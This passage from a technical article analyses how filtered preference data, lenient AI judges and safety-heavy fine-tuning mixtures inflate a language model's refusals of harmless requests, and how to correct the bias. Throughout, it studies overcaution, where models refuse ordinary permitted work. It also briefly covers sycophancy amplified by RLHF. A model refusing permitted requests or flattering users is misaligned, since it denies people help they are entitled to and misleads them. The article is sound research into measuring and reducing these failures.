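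A rough calculation supports this reading. In log-odds, accuracy on harmless prompts changed by −3.17 on the easy split, −1.35 on the normal split and +1.01 on the hard split. Suppose that a reward for refusing shifts all three equally, and that a length penalty shifts the easy and hard splits by the same amount in opposite directions. The reward for refusing is then the midpoint of the easy and hard changes, −1.08, which is close to the −1.35 measured directly on the normal split. The length penalty is half the distance between them, 2.09. These figures are based on how often the model ranks pairs correctly, so they don't estimate the refusal bonus, which is a difference between scores.

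The results on harmful prompts fit the same explanation. On these prompts, rewarding refusals improves accuracy, and penalizing length reduces it only when the refusal is the longer response. Accuracy fell only on that split.

### Restoring 2,112 pairs

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the down-weighted refusals had caused the loss. They reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs with short rejected refusals, less than 3% of the dataset, to 1, kept all the other new weights and retrained the model. Accuracy on harmless prompts now fell by 13 points instead of 44 on the easy split, and by 4.5 points instead of 17 on the normal split. Restoring these weights therefore removed roughly 70% of the loss on each split.

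Accuracy on the hard split rose further, from 89% to 93%. It should have fallen back towards its original 75% if these pairs had merely restored the old preference for long responses, which was possible because the chosen response is much longer in all of them. In the rough calculation above, the reward for refusing shrinks from 1.08 to 0.11, while the length penalty falls only from 2.09 to 1.57.

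The test is good evidence that these pairs mattered, but it doesn't isolate the effect of selection. About 580 of the 2,112 pairs had negative weights, so the model trained on them with the needless refusal marked as the better response, which goes beyond giving true labels too little weight. Restoring the pairs corrected the swapped labels and the low weights at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

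The labels in WildGuardMix also follow from the prompt, so low weights alone can do damage only to the extent that the model confuses harmless prompts with harmful ones. Such confusion is likely when elaborate framing disguises what the user wants.

Two other runs give evidence about the cause. In a single run with a milder setting, accuracy on harmless prompts changed in the same pattern, but less: −25 points on the easy split, −11 on the normal and +9 on the hard. Wang and colleagues also tried a more detailed target, which specified the desired change separately for five kinds of test prompt, including the harmless but alarming ones. The pairs with short rejected refusals then received about the same weights as the rest of the data. Accuracy on harmless prompts fell by only 1.7 points on the easy split and rose by 1.0 on the normal split, but the drop on a separate benchmark, RewardBench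 2, grew from 1.4 points to 4.3.

All of these results come from one dataset and one reweighting method. The 157 harmless prompts were also among those used to calculate the weights, so they weren't an independent test. Such overlap usually makes a method look better than it is, but this one still did badly on them.

### Refusals in the data for safety classifiers

WildGuardMix also serves as training data for guard models that judge whether a response is harmful. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited its labels in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. The dataset contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all of which are labeled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labeled "harmful".

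Developers often collect safe responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without it. Even if every label is correct, a classifier trained on these responses can score well by recognising refusal wording. The Aegis2 dataset adds 5,200 synthetic safe responses that do more than refuse. Some explain the possible harm, and others offer different help or redirect the conversation. Feng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train rely more on refusal wording than classifiers trained on Aegis2, which has more varied safe responses. The classifiers also differ in size and design, so the data may not fully explain the difference in reliance.

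The link between refusal wording and the safe label comes from the choice of models that wrote the responses. No examples were dropped because of their verdicts here, so a developer can create this spurious feature without filtering on outcomes. A classifier's reliance on refusal wording can then affect preference data, because developers such as NVIDIA use safety classifiers to decide which responses may count as chosen. Such a classifier would be more likely to accept refusals than equally safe answers.

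### Judges who favour refusals

A reward model could also favour refusals simply because its judges do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, tested whether judges favour refusals on 49,938 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. He had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. He used a classifier to separate the 2,655 ethical refusals, which cite harm or legality, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as a lack of current data.

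| Judge | Ethical refusals won | Lost | Tied | Wins per loss | Wins per loss, ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 0.16 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 0.46 | 1.09 |

The AI judges penalised ethical refusals less than users did, even in a regression that held response length constant. In that regression, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. Users and GPT-4o both penalised technical refusals by 20 points, and Llama by 29. Pasch suggests that the AI judges treat an ethical refusal as a sign of good behaviour because their own safety training rewarded such refusals.

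GPT-4o gave ethical refusals about 3.9 times as many wins per loss as users did, so replacing users with GPT-4o would shift the results roughly as much as a selection ratio of 3.9. This comparison is approximate because it leaves out ties and the refusals faced opponents of every kind. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic language and verbosity could strongly change which response an AI judge rated safer, even for judges that usually agreed with people.

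Even so, the AI judges preferred ordinary responses to refusals. Their leniency toward refusals could make refusals win on borderline prompts, but is unlikely to do so on prompts where people clearly want an answer. It also can't explain why Wang and colleagues' reward model changed, because no judge reviewed the pairs again between the two training runs. Users aren't a neutral standard either, since someone who asks for help with a crime may vote against a refusal that most people would approve of. Pasch takes no position on whether users or AI judges are right.

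Both explanations can be true, and their effects add. If users prefer an answer to a refusal four times out of five, the refusal trails by 1.39 in log-odds. Judges as lenient as GPT-4o would cut this to about 0.03, and a selection ratio of 2 would then put the refusal ahead by 0.67. Correcting only for selection would leave the effect of the judges' leniency. Having people judge a random sample of the same pairs can measure that leniency, but measuring selection requires the pairs that the developer threw away.

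### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary the selection ratio of mixed pairs in a reward model while keeping the prompts, judges and labels the same. The closest is the restoration test by Wang and colleagues, which raised the average weight of pairs with a rejected refusal from 0.51 to 0.96 and so brought the selection ratio from 1.9 back to 1.0. This test compares only two values of the ratio, and the swapped labels affect the comparison.

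*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) set the strength of a spurious correlation to 10% or 90% in the training data for DPO and two other fine-tuning methods. The stronger correlation often, but not always, reduced performance. The tasks were mathematics, following instructions with constraints and answering questions about documents, so the results don't show how a reward model would treat refusals.

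A developer could test this directly with fairly modest resources, starting from a full set of verdicts on borderline prompts where judges compared refusals with answers of similar length. Filtering these verdicts at ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 20 would give four training sets, which the developer could trim to the same size. The developer would then train a reward model on each set and measure the average gap between refusals and answers on unfiltered pairs. If the formula for the refusal bonus holds, the gap at ratios of 2, 5 and 20 should be 0.69, 1.61 and 3.00 higher than at a ratio of 1. A smaller rise could mean that ordinary prompts in the training data limited the bonus. A rise on prompts outside the filtered topics would show how far the bonus spreads.

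## From a biased reward to a model that refuses too much

A refusal bonus affects users only once a developer trains a policy on the reward model's scores or uses them to choose among a policy's answers. Both methods favour high-scoring responses, so a modest bonus can lead to a large rise in refusals. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove several theorems that quantify this rise. They wrote about agreement with a user's false beliefs, but the proofs apply to any trait that a response either has or lacks, including refusal.

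### How a constant bonus multiplies the odds of refusing

Zhao's formula for the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and divides the result by Z(x). The optimisation strength is η = 1/β. A higher η means a weaker penalty, so the policy moves further towards high-scoring responses.

Now add a bonus b to the score of every refusal. The bonus multiplies the weight of each refusal by exp(ηb) and leaves the weight of each answer alone. Z(x) cancels from the odds, so

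odds of refusing with the bonus = exp(ηb) · odds of refusing without it

If the bonus comes from a selection ratio k, then b is ln k and the factor is k^η. The result is exact even if some refusals score much higher than others. The table shows the factor's effect on a class of prompts that the policy would refuse 5% of the time under the unbiased reward.

| Selection ratio | Refusal bonus | Refused at strength 0.5 | Refused at strength 1 | Refused at strength 2 |
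|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 11% | 21% | 57% |
| 20 | 3.00 | 19% | 51% | 95% |

The table holds the unbiased refusal rate at 5% to isolate the effect of the bonus. In practice, this rate also changes with optimisation strength, because stronger optimisation reduces refusals wherever the reward favours answers.

Suppose a policy refuses 20% of borderline prompts before training, judges prefer the answer four times out of five, and all refusals of a prompt get one score and all answers another. The unbiased reward cuts refusals to 5.9% at strength 1 and 1.5% at strength 2. A reward model trained with a selection ratio of 5 raises them to 24% and 28%. On plainly harmless prompts, where judges prefer the answer 99 times in 100, even the biased reward cuts refusals from 20% to 1.2% at strength 1. The bonus therefore causes most of its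 extra refusals on prompts where the judges' preference for an answer is weaker than the bonus.

### How the spread of scores matters

Scores usually differ among refusals and among answers. The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers this case. Let g(y) be 1 if response y is a refusal and 0 if it isn't. Then

change in the refusal rate = Cov(g, exp(η · r)) / Z(x)

The covariance is taken over responses from the starting policy. If p is that policy's refusal rate, the formula becomes

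change in the refusal rate = p · (1 − p) · (m_R − m_C) / Z(x)

Here m_R is the average of exp(η · r) over the starting policy's refusals, and m_C is the same average over its answers. Refusals become more common exactly when m_R is larger than m_C.

In the earlier example with four responses, the clear and rambling answers scored 2.0 and 1.0. A selection ratio of 5 raised the scores of the polite and curt refusals from 0.6 and 0.0 to 2.2 and 1.6. Suppose the starting policy gives each answer 45% of the time and each refusal 5%, so it refuses 10% of the time. At strength 1, m_C is about 5.1. Without the bonus, m_R is 1.4 and training lowers the refusal rate to 3%. With the bonus, m_R is 7.1 and training raises the refusal rate to 13%.

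Under weak optimisation, exp(η · r) is close to 1 + η · r, so only the average scores matter. A small amount of optimisation therefore increases refusals if the starting policy's refusals have a higher average score than its answers (the mean-gap condition). Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most. If 95% of the answers in the example were clear, answers would average 1.95 and refusals 1.91, so the biased reward would reduce refusals from 10% to 9.9% at strength 1. But the polite refusal still has the highest score, so the refusal rate would rise to 15% at strength 5 and 32% at strength 10. A developer who tested only a lightly trained policy would miss the problem.

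Shapira and colleagues also connect the mean gap to the preference data. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the judges' preferences, refusals have the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds in mixed pairs favour refusing. If the fit is imperfect, the average log-odds still determine which response type scores higher on average, provided they are large enough. For instance, if all probabilities in mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by one percentage point on average, average log-odds above 0.11 guarantee that refusals score higher on average. In the borderline example, selection raised the log-odds to 0.22.

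### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use the reward model without further training, by drawing N responses from the policy and returning the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N sampling. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the refusal rate = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is a response's reward quantile, the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than it does. Only the ranking of responses enters this formula. A bonus that leaves every refusal ranked below every answer has no effect, whereas one that lifts every refusal just above every answer has the largest possible effect.

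In the second case, the system refuses whenever at least one of the N draws is a refusal. If the policy refuses 5% of the time on a single draw, the system refuses 19% of the time with 4 draws, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. In the borderline example, selection moved the reward for refusals from 1.39 below the reward for answers to 0.22 above it, which would be enough to produce this effect.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy with public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then applied best-of-N to a different model's responses. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the theory's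 prediction of when sycophancy rises or falls, but the experiment didn't test refusals. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a related problem in a training run that did involve refusals. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on harmful and harmless prompts together. On harmful prompts, one reward scored the safety of the final answer and another depended on how harmful the model's reasoning was. The answers stopped getting safer early on, but the reward on reasoning continued to dominate the optimisation. Both kinds of prompt shared a single limit on how far the model could drift from its starting point, and over-refusal got worse. A second reward caused this, rather than selected data, but the case shows that refusals can keep rising after answers stop getting safer.

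### A near-perfect margin that changed nothing

The factor p · (1 − p) also means that even a large reward for refusing changes little if the starting policy almost never refuses a type of prompt, because p is then close to zero. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) gives an example from a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters.

The model complied with harmful requests, and the team tried three times to correct this with DPO. In the second attempt, the team paired harmful answers written by the model itself with good refusals. After 153 training steps, the model preferred the refusal in nearly every training pair, and the margin between the two responses reached 1.03, which the team describes as perfect. But the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. The other two attempts also failed, including one that used about 28,400 pairs from outside sources.

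Menezes and colleagues explain that the margin compares two fixed texts, whereas the model's behaviour depends on which words it picks when it writes freely. The numbers fit this explanation. DPO software normally multiplies the change in log-probability by β, which was 0.1 here, before reporting it, so the reported gain of 0.85 for the refusals would mean that they became about 4,900 times as likely on average. Even after such an increase, a refusal that began with one chance in ten million would have only about one chance in 2,000.

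With 16 prompts, the true refusal rate could have been as high as 19%. Even so, the result suggests that reward gaps alone are not a reliable measure of the damage. A refusal bonus is more dangerous when the policy already refuses some harmless requests, as many do after supervised training on safety data.

### Supervised training on refusals

Most experiments on the mix of safety data concern that supervised stage, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce one response per prompt, a refusal if the prompt is harmful and an answer otherwise. While developing Llama 2 in 2023, Meta found that false refusals increased as it added safety data.

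*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) fine-tuned five models and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. When the training data contained only refusals, the models soon refused nearly everything. Llama 3 8B refused 10% of the harmless prompts before training, 27% after five steps and 100% after ten steps (320 examples). The two Qwen models took longer, but both refused more than 80% by step 30.

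Adding helpful examples prevented this collapse. Each cell in the next table shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

| Model | Before training | 5% refusals in the data | 20% refusals | 30% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 17.7 / 92.4 | 25.8 / 94.7 | 28.1 / 94.7 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 8.6 / 79.0 | 13.3 / 86.8 | 14.9 / 88.2 (25% refusals) |
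| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 26.1 / 93.5 | 34.9 / 96.2 | 35.9 / 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.0 | 32.4 / 95.8 | 35.3 / 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.8 / 92.0 | 27.8 / 95.8 | 30.6 / 96.0 |

From the 5% column to the last, the log-odds of refusing rose by 0.46 to 0.64 on harmless prompts and by 0.38 to 0.82 on harmful ones. The two increases were similar within each model, differing by at most 0.21. The extra refusals therefore made the models more likely to refuse in general, with little or no improvement in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A refusal bonus would have a similar effect, although these models were trained without a reward model.

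The first 5% was more useful. It widened the difference in log-odds between harmful and harmless prompts in all five models. It also more than doubled over-refusal in Llama and both Qwen models, but greatly reduced it in Fanar, which had started with the highest rate.

Zbib and colleagues warn that these runs don't isolate the effect of the ratio, because the total amount of training also varied. Single runs can also be misleading. Four further ALLaM runs with 20% refusals had over-refusal rates ranging from 12% to 23%, although they differed only in the order of the examples in the file, which the training software probably reshuffled anyway. The classifier that counted refusals agreed with human reviewers on 89% of the responses they checked, but it found fewer refusals of harmless prompts (16.7% against the reviewers' 23.3% in one balanced sample).

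Harmless prompts that resemble attacks are harder for a model to learn. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on harmful prompts alone led two models to refuse over 78% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts in this style, with helpful answers, lowered the rate only to between 30% and 66%. The refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues identified could explain why equal numbers weren't enough.

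### The Manacá mixtures

After DPO failed, Menezes and colleagues switched to supervised training and adjusted the mixture of training examples over three versions. The general examples were ordinary instructions, and the helpful examples were harmless requests on topics close to those of the refusals.

| Version | Refusals | Helpful examples | General examples | General share | Harmful prompts refused | Over-refusal |
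|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 10.6% | 100% | 50.0% |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 48.7% | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 48.3% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

Before version 2, the team expanded the refusal data without adding general examples, so the share of general examples fell. Restoring that share cut over-refusal by about half, but version 3 still refused some requests, such as how to help a friend in crisis. The last improvement came after the team nearly doubled the helpful examples and repeated those about people in crisis, while keeping the share of general examples almost the same.

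The team then varied the general share across six levels between 10% and 60%, keeping the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples fixed. Over-refusal was 32.4% at the lowest level, 8.8% at a 40% share, 5.9% at 50% and 11.8% at 60%. The model refused every harmful test prompt at shares up to 30%, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them at higher shares. The team recommends a general share of about 40%.

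The test used only 34 harmless and 16 harmful prompts, with one training run for each share of general examples. The 95% interval for over-refusal is about 19% to 49% at the lowest share and 2% to 19% at the 50% share, so the broad decline is probably real. The rise at 60% is only two extra refusals and could easily be chance. The number of refusals in the training set was fixed, so raising the share of general examples also increased the set from about 2,000 examples to 4,500.

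Menezes and colleagues later tested version 4 on larger sets, where it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The final model's result is therefore much better supported than the shape of the curve.

### When more safety data does not help

Extra safety data doesn't reliably make a model safer, so it may not justify the additional refusals of harmless prompts. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and translation. Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples and measured how often the models responded unsafely to harmful prompts, averaged over the seven tasks.

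| Model | No safety data | Random Aegis examples | Random BeaverTails examples | BeaverTails examples chosen by DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 7.5% | 59.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 13.8% | 50.1% | 12.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 37.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% |

Random examples from Aegis helped all three models, while random examples from BeaverTails made all three less safe. Zhang and colleagues blame low-quality responses in BeaverTails. One supposedly safe response goes along with the idea of slipping an insect into someone's food.

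They also varied the proportion of safety data for the mathematics task and measured over-refusal on XSTest. Safer settings generally had higher over-refusal. With BeaverTails, larger proportions made the models less safe. With Aegis, a small amount made the models much safer, but adding more sometimes made them less safe again.

DataRx itself uses a kind of selection by outcome. It compares the model's own response to a harmful prompt with the refusal in the dataset, and favours examples where the dataset's response has a much stronger refusal signal. In a simpler test, the team gave every prompt the same one-sentence refusal and compared prompts the model had failed with those it had already refused. Training on the failures made the models safer, which is a good reason to collect failures and helps explain why developers do. But the refusal in each example was fixed before the selection,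 so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone filters judges' verdicts.

Too little harmful data can also be a problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tested 250 prompts that only seemed toxic alongside a number of toxic prompts that rose from 250 to 1,250. The best results came at two to three toxic prompts for each seemingly toxic one. With fewer, a small Qwen model didn't learn to separate the two types, and with more, the toxic examples dominated the loss. The experiment used a special contrastive training stage, so the ratio may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) varied the two amounts separately and settled on 1,200 examples of each, which also suggests that no single ratio is best in general.

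Over-refusal can change a great deal even when the data mixture stays the same. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection enlarged its safety teacher, the model that guides this part of training, from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or training recipe. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. One possible reason is that a larger teacher is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

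### Preference training with and without losing refusals

A supervised example has no losing response, so it has no selection ratio. A comparison by Zbib and colleagues is more directly relevant because it used preference training. After supervised training, they applied DPO with 10,000 pairs on harmful prompts, where a refusal always beat a harmful answer, and 10,000 pairs on harmless prompts. In the first version, the harmless pairs compared two helpful answers, so refusals won every pair that compared a refusal with an answer. In the second, the harmless pairs compared a helpful answer with a refusal, and the refusal always lost.

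| Model | Harmless prompts refused before DPO | After DPO, refusals win every mixed pair | After DPO, refusals lose on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% | 17.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6% | 17.8% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% | 14.7% | 13.8% |

One-sided pairs do not appear to be the main cause of over-refusal. If they were, the second version should have produced far fewer refusals, but it made almost no difference in three models, and Llama refused slightly more. The one-sided version even reduced over-refusal in both Qwen models, which also became less likely to refuse harmful prompts.

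This result doesn't fit a simple account in which winning refusals always make a model refuse more. It may still be consistent with the theory, because the harmless prompts came from a general collection. If the models already answered nearly all of them, training on losing refusals would have changed little, and any change might not have carried over to the test prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless. The training was also brief and unstable. Another Llama run on one-sided pairs, which differed only in the nominal order of the data, refused 75% of the harmless prompts.

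Other results are just as mixed. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, DPO after supervised training lowered false refusals to 11% and the model still refused every harmful test prompt, but raters judged about 95% of the refusals to be low quality. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) found that preference training for safety can raise over-refusal above its starting level in models that also read images. Cohere, in *Command A* (2025), calls preference training "crucial in limiting over-refusal" but less efficient than supervised training at making a model safer. However, Cohere took its safety model's preference pairs mainly from helpfulness data and its supervised examples from safety data, so the difference may come from the data and not the method.

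In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of safety data in DPO more directly, adding either 20,000 or 60,000 safety examples to about 260,000 general ones. For Llama 3 8B, the share of safe responses to difficult real requests rose from 54% before training to 71% with the smaller amount and 78% with the larger. Its average score on general benchmarks stayed at 67% with the smaller amount but fell to 60% with the larger, and Qwen2 7B showed the same pattern. Tan and colleagues call the resulting model "overly safe", but the benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and reading, so lost ability could explain the fall just as well as refusals could.

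### Separating prompts from outcomes

When a developer adds harmful prompts with refusals as the preferred responses, the mix of prompts in the dataset changes and the share of refusals among the preferred responses rises. The experiments on mixtures can't separate the effects of these two changes. A better design keeps the same pairs and changes only which response is labeled as preferred.

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, did this with 465 pairs. A language model recorded facts about each prompt and response, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the response refused. Fixed rules then turned these facts into a preference. One set of labels used a single reading of the prompt for both responses. For the other set, the language model reread the prompt with each response, so its interpretation could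 differ between the two.

Lyu and Rahmani trained the same policy with DPO on both sets of labels, using five random seeds. With the shared-reading labels, it refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, 3.0 percentage points less than with the other labels. The refusal rate on toxic prompts didn't differ detectably. Labels can therefore change over-refusal even when the prompts and responses stay the same. The effect was small, as one might expect from 465 pairs, and they call the comparison exploratory. They changed the labels, not which pairs stayed in the data.

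Wang and colleagues tested reweighting only on the reward model. The missing step is to train policies on rewards with known selection ratios and check whether the odds of refusing grow by a factor of k^η.

Refusal rates of commercial models can't fill this gap, because developers rarely publish enough about their data to trace the cause. Comparisons between models can also be hard to interpret. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) scored models on 166 prompts from categories that leading models typically refuse. A higher score meant fewer refusals, except in three categories where refusals raised the score. GPT-5 scored 11, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 15, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24 and Grok 4 scored 51. Newer models have replaced these, and a low score was not necessarily a fault, since some of the requests may have deserved a refusal.

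## Correcting the reward with weights or a prior adjustment

A developer who knows the selection ratio also knows the size of the refusal bonus, and can remove it without collecting new comparisons. Statisticians have two standard ways to do this. Inverse-selection weighting gives each kept pair extra weight to stand in for similar pairs that the filter dropped. Prior correction fits the selected data as they are and then subtracts the bonus. In simple cases both recover the judges' preferences exactly, but they can disagree when the reward model is misspecified, and neither works if the developer kept no pairs in which the compliant response won.

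### Weighting the kept pairs

Manski and Lerman proposed the weights for their commuter surveys, and King and Zeng give them for data with two outcomes. If events make up a share τ of the population and a share ȳ of the sample, each event gets the weight τ/ȳ and each non-event gets (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ). The analyst multiplies each observation's term in the log-likelihood by its weight and fits the model as usual.

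In the running example, the developer kept all 200 refusal wins and 160 of the 800 compliant wins, which raised the refusals' share of wins from 20% to 55.6%. The weights are 0.2/0.556 = 0.36 for a refusal win and 0.8/0.444 = 1.8 for a compliant win. Only their ratio affects the fit, so the developer can simply use the inverse of each pair's probability of being kept, which gives weights of 1 and 5. The reward model then minimises

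weighted loss = −Σ wᵢ · log σ(r(xᵢ, chosen) − r(xᵢ, rejected))

With a weight of 5, the 160 compliant wins count as 800, while the 200 refusal wins still count as 200. Refusals therefore win 20% of the weighted comparisons, and the fitted gap returns from +0.22 to the judges' −1.39. If the filter also dropped comparisons between two answers, the remaining ones also need a weight of 5.

The same weights also correct accuracies measured on a held-out test set drawn from the selected pairs. Without them, the biased reward model looked more accurate than the unbiased one. With weights of 1 and 5, the biased model's accuracy returns to 20% and the unbiased model's to 80%. A developer can run this check without retraining.

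Unequal weights usually make estimates less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 200 + 160 × 25 = 4,200, so the 360 kept pairs have an effective sample size of about 238. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being estimated, which isn't true when they depend on who won. If the model fits a single gap to all the pairs, the corrected gap has a standard error of 0.106, and a random sample would need about 556 pairs to match that. The effective sample size is therefore best treated as a warning about uneven weights.

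### Subtracting the constant

Prior correction leaves the data unweighted. King and Zeng's formula for a logit model is

corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) · (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

In the example, the expression in square brackets is (0.8/0.2) × (0.556/0.444) = 4 × 1.25 = 5, so the formula subtracts ln 5, which is the refusal bonus.

A Bradley-Terry model has no intercept, so the developer has to subtract the constant from the scores of refusals. With g(y) again equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the correction after training is

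corrected r(x, y) = fitted r(x, y) − g(y) · ln k

This correction lowers the gap in the running example from 0.22 to −1.39. In the earlier example with four responses, it brings the polite refusal's reward back down from 2.2 to 0.6, below the rewards of both answers.

The developer can instead make the correction during training. Fithian and Hastie note that fitting a logit and then subtracting the constant is equivalent to including the constant as a fixed offset for every data point. In a reward model, the offset has to change sign with the winner:

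loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + ln k · [g(chosen) − g(rejected)])

The offset is +ln k if a refusal beat an answer, −ln k if an answer beat a refusal, and zero for all other pairs. With k = 5 and the judges' true gap of −1.39, the model predicts that refusals win σ(−1.39 + 1.61) = 55.6% of the kept pairs. This matches the data, so the scores no longer have to include the bonus. The developer drops the offset when using the trained model. The same term works in DPO, which has no separate reward to adjust afterwards. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of correction logit adjustment.

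Subtracting the bonus after training and including it as an offset during training can give different results if the network learns only part of the bonus, perhaps because training stopped early or ordinary prompts limited it. Suppose the fitted gap is −0.39, which contains a bonus of 1.00 instead of the full ln 5, or 1.61. Subtracting ln 5 would lower the gap to −2.00 instead of the correct −1.39, so the model would score refusals too low. The offset is safer here because the model never has to learn the bonus, but it requires another training run.

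Both versions should also define a refusal the same way the filter did. If the filter treated partial answers as compliant, g should be 0 for them, even if a reader would call some of them refusals.

### What the developer has to know

A developer who recorded the selection rates can easily calculate the weights and offsets. Without that record, the developer needs only the share of refusal wins in the original pool. King and Zeng suggest estimating this kind of share from a random sample in which the researcher measures only the outcome. For preference data, this means judging a random sample of mixed pairs from the pool. If refusals win 40 of 200 such pairs, the estimated log-odds of a refusal win are −1.39, with a 95% interval of about ±0.35.

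A rough estimate of the ratio is sometimes enough. In the running example, refusals won 1.25 times as many kept pairs as answers did, so any selection ratio above 1.25 means judges actually preferred the answers. A developer who knows only that the ratio was between 3 and 8 can, ignoring sampling error, conclude the true gap was between −0.88 and −1.86.

A single ratio isn't enough if the filter varied by topic. In the earlier example, the developer filtered 500 chemistry pairs at a ratio of 20 and left 500 medical pairs alone, which gave refusals an apparent bonus of 0.64 in the totals. Subtracting 0.64 everywhere would leave refusals ahead by 0.97 in chemistry and increase their deficit in medicine from 1.39 to 2.03. The developer has to subtract ln 20 in chemistry and nothing in medicine.

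King and Zeng also require the researcher to select cases at random within each outcome, or to take all of them. Reviewers who kept only the most thorough winning answers would violate this condition, because the chance of keeping a compliant win would depend on how thorough the answer was. If they kept no compliant wins, neither correction would work, because there would be no compliant wins to give a larger weight and no finite gap to subtract from.

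### Estimated weights and a known bias

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, tested weights that the analyst had to estimate. They studied whether a model's answers follow from its written reasoning. Some researchers examine this only on problems the model answered correctly, which is a form of outcome-dependent selection.

Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems and then changed an intermediate value. A program computed the new correct answer, so they could check whether a model adapted to the change even on problems it had originally got wrong. GLM-5.3 adapted correctly on 50.7% of 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of the 515 it had first answered correctly. Selecting on correct answers had therefore raised the score by 7.4 percentage points. Selection also raised the scores of three other models, by 1.6 to 6.0 points,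 though only the largest of these increases was statistically significant.

They then tried to recover the 50.7% from the 515 selected problems. They weighted each problem by the inverse of its chance of being answered correctly, which a logistic model predicted from the number of editable operations. The weighted score was 56.4%, so the weights removed only 23% of the gap. Estimating the chance separately for each number of editable operations removed 34%.

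The weights removed so little because the number of operations explained only part of the selection. Even among problems with the same number of operations, the model adapted more often when its first answer had been correct, and these differences made up 57% of the gap. The effective sample size was 472 out of 515, so weighting lost little precision, but this figure doesn't measure the remaining bias.

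This isn't a test of weights based on known selection rates, because Pan and Pan's filter never kept a wrong answer. The weights could work only if correctness and adaptation were unrelated for a given number of operations.

A similar shortcut would fail more completely in a reward model. Suppose a developer has lost the selection records and uses only the topic of each prompt to estimate the chance that a pair was kept. Refusal wins and compliant wins on the same topic then get the same weight, so weighting doesn't change the share of refusal wins within each topic. If the reward model can tell the topics apart, these weights remove none of the refusal bonus.

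### When the two corrections disagree

If the reward model can reproduce the judges' preferences, weighting and prior correction give the same scores in large samples. If the model is misspecified, the scores can differ, because weighting still gives the fit that the developer would have obtained from the unfiltered pool, while the result of prior correction depends on the filter.

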